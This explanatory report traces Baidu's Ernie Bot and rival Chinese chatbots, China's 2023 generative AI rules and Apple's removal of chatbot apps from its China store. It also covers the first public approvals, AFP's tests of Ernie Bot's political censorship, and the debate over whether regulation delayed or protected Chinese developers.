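Baidu's years of work on language models gave it only a short-lived advantage. In spring 2023 Ding had expected the advantage to last, because much of the skill of training these models comes from experience. But Alibaba and ByteDance brought out their own chatbots, and in 2024 Chinese companies began cutting prices steeply to win customers. Baidu had been charging 59.9 yuan (about US$8) a month for Ernie 4. In February 2025, after DeepSeek and ByteDance had undercut the market again, it announced that Ernie Bot would be free from April (Lim, 2025, *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*). Baidu had lost ground even though, by its own count, it had 430 million users.

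Xinmei Shen covered Baidu's attempt to recover in *Baidu launches new AI models, touts superiority to DeepSeek, OpenAI on benchmarks*. On 16 March 2025, two years to the day after Li's first presentation, the company released Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It also made Ernie Bot free immediately, two weeks earlier than planned. Baidu said that X1 matched DeepSeek's R1 at half the price, but gave no test results for X1. Shen wrote that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were "galloping ahead" in winning users.

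No single company has taken Baidu's place, but DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, are the best-known Chinese developers abroad. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks largely by itself, and Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3. ByteDance has one of the strongest video generators, Gul notes, and models from the phone maker Xiaomi handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their release. Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime still develop models, among at least a dozen other Chinese companies. The South China Morning Post now describes the race differently, reporting in July 2026 that Chinese advances had "intensified pressure on US rivals" (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

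## New rules, Apple's app removals and the first public releases

On 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba formally presented Tongyi Qianwen, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Shen discussed them that spring on the SCMP podcast *Who makes the rules for AI chatbots?*, the second half of a two-part special presented by Holly Chik. According to its description on the podcast directory Chartable, Shen analysed the draft and its likely effect on China's chatbot industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compared AI regulation in China, the US and Europe, and discussed possible cooperation between them. As with the February podcast, no transcript appears to exist, and the description doesn't indicate whether Shen thought the draft too strict.

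### What companies had to do before a launch

The draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) required companies to file details of their algorithms and submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering generative AI to the public. The assessment came under existing rules for online services that can influence public opinion. The filing came under rules written for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a feed.

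The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, in July, and it took effect on 15 August. Ye (2023), in *China says generative AI rules to apply only to products*, described its tone as softer than the draft's. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows these changes:

| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
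|---|---|---|
| Steps before launch | Security assessment and algorithm filing for all public services | The same steps, but only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | Not clearly exempt | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
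| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its accuracy and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve both |
| Prohibited answers | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must stop them promptly, correct the model and report them, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Users' identities | Users must give their real identities | No such clause |
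| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws did not cover | No separate fine, but authorities can suspend a service |

The change to the accuracy rule probably helped developers most, because no company could have guaranteed true answers from an LLM. Dropping the fine mattered much less, since the maximum was only about US$14,000. The narrower security assessment requirement can't have helped Baidu or Alibaba much either, because a chatbot that answers anyone's questions on almost any subject can plausibly influence public opinion.

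The political limits hardly changed between the draft and the final rules. Both required services to follow "core socialist values" and prohibited content that incited subversion or separatism. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the draft's sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their training data. This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because Article 7 still required providers to use data from lawful sources.

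Companies subject to the rules helped soften them. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from industry and legal experts, and name Baidu and SenseTime among the companies involved.

### Apple's removals on 1 August

On 1 August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its China store. Shen reported the removals using data from Qimai, a Chinese company that tracks mobile apps.

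The apps included Spark, a chatbot from the speech-technology company iFlytek that had launched with much publicity on 29 June, and ChatGAi Plus, which offered a chatbot, translation and writing help. ChatGAi Plus had ranked ninth among the store's paid apps before Apple removed it that afternoon.

Apple told developers in a notice that it had removed the apps "because they include content that is illegal in ...". It referred to tighter rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. Zhenlu Zuo, a developer of OpenCat, an app for using ChatGPT, posted a screenshot of the notice on X.

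The deep synthesis rules had been in force since January. Apple urged developers to comply with them, which included getting a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The CAC's security assessment was separate. Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store* quotes another line of the notice, in which Apple told OpenCat's developers that the app was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permits".

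Spark was back in the store on Wednesday morning, after an absence that TechNode put at 12 hours. iFlytek had told investors that it had updated the app, as Shen's article also reports.

### Who decided on the removals

Shen's article doesn't name an authority that ordered Apple to act, and the other evidence conflicts. TechNode reported that Apple's notice described the removals as "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". The passages that Shen and Gizmodo quote from Apple's notice to OpenCat don't include that phrase. Gizmodo's passage includes "based on our review", which suggests that Apple itself had assessed the app.

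Apple had been more explicit about why it removed Damus, a social media app, from the China store earlier that year. iMore's *Apple yanks Twitter-like app from the App Store citing Chinese demands* quotes a notice in which Apple told Damus's developer that it was acting "per demand from the CAC". Apple could have cited a similar demand about the chatbots if it had received one, though nothing obliged it to.

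An order is still quite likely, because removing more than a hundred similar apps in one day looks more like a response to an instruction than routine checking. But Apple could also have acted early to avoid trouble when the Interim Measures took effect. It often removes apps without any government involvement. Of the 116,117 apps it took down worldwide in 2023, 76,887 had broken its own design guideline, according to MacRumors (2024). AppleCensorship's *Isolation By Design*, a campaign group's report, criticizes Apple for giving little detail about the legal basis for its removals in China, which makes cases like this hard to settle.

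It is also unclear how the apps were chosen. A link to ChatGPT explains OpenCat's removal but not Spark's, because iFlytek had built Spark on its own model. Lack of CAC approval doesn't explain the choice either, since Baidu's Ernie Bot app had no approval and stayed in the store. TechNode reported that a source close to regulators had told the Chinese outlet China Star Market that the apps' collection and use of data fell short of required standards. That fits Spark's quick return after an update, although the same source expected the apps to be gone for a long time. Apple may well have removed different apps for different reasons.

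### How others used Shen's report

Technology websites and analysts quickly picked up Shen's report. 9to5Mac (2023) repeated its main findings on the same day, too early to include Spark's return. AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* (2023) compared the removals with Apple's much larger purges of games from the China store, including one of 94,000 titles. Trivium China's 3 August briefing, *App(le) picking* (2023), credited the SCMP and wrote that Apple had tied the removals to China's AI regulations, which was a fair summary of the notice. Gizmodo went further and called the removals part of the government's "generative AI purge".

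Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, made the claim more firmly still in her paper *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that Apple "was ordered to remove a hundred generative AI chatbot apps". She gave this as an example of how quickly Chinese regulators had reacted to ChatGPT, along with their instruction to Tencent and Ant Group not to offer it. Her only source for the sentence about Apple is Shen's article, which reports the removals and Apple's explanation but no order. Zhang may be right about the order, but TechNode's story would have been a better source.

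### From invited testers to the public

In early July Baidu released a free iPhone app for Ernie Bot, nearly four months after unveiling the chatbot. Baidu said the service was still in beta and the app would "facilitate better testing", according to TechNode (2023). Anyone could download the app, but only people Baidu had already accepted as testers could use it straight away. Cao reported in *Chinese online search giant Baidu’s Ernie Bot joins iFlytek’s Spark* that the CAC had not yet licensed any generative AI product.

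The first approvals came on 31 August, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. *Baidu’s Ernie Bot generative AI service received 33 million questions* (Jiang, 2023) lists Baidu and SenseTime among the approved companies. Two others were Baichuan, a new company started by the founder of the search engine Sogou, and the state-backed Zhipu AI. Baidu opened its chatbot first, and Baichuan and Zhipu followed the same day, according to DW's *China* (2023).

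Zhang counts eight approved companies, while Daily Sabah reports that Chinese media counted 11, including ByteDance and Tencent. Sun and Zeng also cite a report that 11 had been approved by 4 September. They add that some of the companies may not have been required to file their algorithms and may have done so to reduce later risks.

Baidu said on Weibo that Ernie Bot received more than 33.42 million questions in its first 24 hours, or nearly 390 a second. Qimai counted 313,610 downloads from Apple's store that Thursday, which put the app at the top of the chart, and another 2.4 million from Android stores. These figures show great curiosity, but they don't measure how many people found the chatbot useful or came back. The download counts also exclude people who used Ernie Bot without the app. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu had added a "dialogue" button to its search results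 that opened a chat with Ernie Bot.

Robin Li said that opening the chatbot to hundreds of millions of people would help improve its model, because their feedback would cover a broader range of uses. Kai Wang, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn (2023), that all the approved companies could now fine-tune their products faster than competitors.

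Alibaba's cloud division said at the end of August that it had completed its filings for Tongyi Qianwen. Alibaba opened the model to the public on 13 September, 13 days after Ernie Bot's public release. The South China Morning Post's *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to public* reported that Alibaba had already worked with other companies on applications based on the model.

### Political questions

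When Ernie Bot opened to the public, the news agency AFP tested it on politically sensitive subjects, and Hong Kong Free Press (2023) published the results. On some, the chatbot repeated the government's position. It called Taiwan "part of the sacred territory of the People's Republic of China" and added that China did not rule out using force. It described the 2019 protests in Hong Kong as the work of "radical forces" and left out the broader grievances behind them.

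Ernie Bot replied that it had no "relevant information" when asked what happened in China in 1989. When AFP asked about the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, the chatbot suggested changing the topic. It blocked a more specific question about Beijing on 4 June, as well as one about whether the government controlled it directly.

The wording of a question affected whether Ernie Bot answered it. The chatbot blocked a question about how many Uyghurs China had detained in Xinjiang, but answered one that used the official name for the detention sites, "vocational skills education and training centres". It said some people believed attendance was compulsory, but that there was no official confirmation. Asked in English about Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, it credited her with "significant contributions to Taiwan's democratic development", which was far from the official line.

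These results suggest that Baidu relied partly on filters that reacted to particular words, and that the filters worked less well in English. But AFP's test was small, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. The test also doesn't show which limits regulators demanded and which Baidu added as a precaution. Jiang reported that the SCMP's own tests and users' screenshots likewise showed questions Ernie Bot couldn't answer and some unfair answers.

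### Did the rules delay Chinese companies or help them?

When the draft came out in April, Fortune (2023) found it "hard to see how the measures won't seriously hold back" companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime. The headline of Cai's report on the draft, *AI developers must ‘learn to dance with shackles on’*, allowed for progress, but under constraint.

The dates partly support this view. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public the day it launched, while Ernie Bot took five and a half months to go from its unveiling to general release. Baidu meanwhile lost feedback from ordinary users, which by Li's own account would have improved the model. But some of the wait may have been because Ernie Bot wasn't ready in March, rather than because of regulation. The two months between the iPhone app and the public opening are better evidence of a regulatory delay, because by July Baidu had a product it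 could distribute widely and the government had not yet allowed general release.

Zhang argued that the rules helped Chinese companies. In April she told the SCMP that the draft would not be too onerous because Chinese internet companies were used to controlling content (South China Morning Post's *China’s internet watchdog proposes rules, security assessment for AI tools*). She developed the argument in October in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (Zhang, 2023), writing that the final rules had dropped the draft's hardest demands and that large companies could easily afford to comply with the rest. The CAC had approved eight companies within about two weeks.

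She also compared China with Europe and the US. Italy had temporarily halted OpenAI's operations there over data protection, and the European Union was preparing an AI law that would impose many duties before launch. American developers faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. Zhang expected Chinese regulators and courts to be more lenient.

In a later paper, Zhang argued that such rules might help an industry. In China, she wrote, policy often counts for more than the text of a law, so companies and officials read a new law as a sign of what the leadership wants. The Interim Measures encouraged innovation and directed companies, universities and public bodies to work together. Zhang thought this signalled that investing in AI was safe, which mattered after the government's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022.

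The quick approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. The two weeks are counted from when the Interim Measures took effect, but Baidu had been running an invite-only test since March and the April draft had already described the required steps, so companies had months to prepare. Zhang's own paper cites lawyers who found the new security assessment slow to complete and stricter than earlier ones for online services.

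There is better evidence that Chinese companies gained from protection against ChatGPT. The service was already officially unavailable in China, and the August removals eliminated apps that gave people another way to reach it, a month before Ernie Bot opened. The Interim Measures also let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they broke Chinese rules. So although Baidu and Alibaba lost some time with users, an American rival couldn't legally win those users in the meantime. Small developers such as OpenCat's got no similar benefit.

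Zhang warned that this approach could leave citizens without protection and entrench the largest companies, and she didn't claim that it was good for China in the long run. In the later paper, she also warned that regulators might react too late to a serious accident.

Baidu did not make easy profits from Ernie Bot, even though it was protected from competition with ChatGPT. According to estimates by the app research firm Sensor Tower, reported by Fortune (2024), ByteDance's chatbot was more popular than Baidu's by May 2024. Ernie Bot, the only one of the five leading Chinese chatbots with a paid subscription, had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases since its launch.
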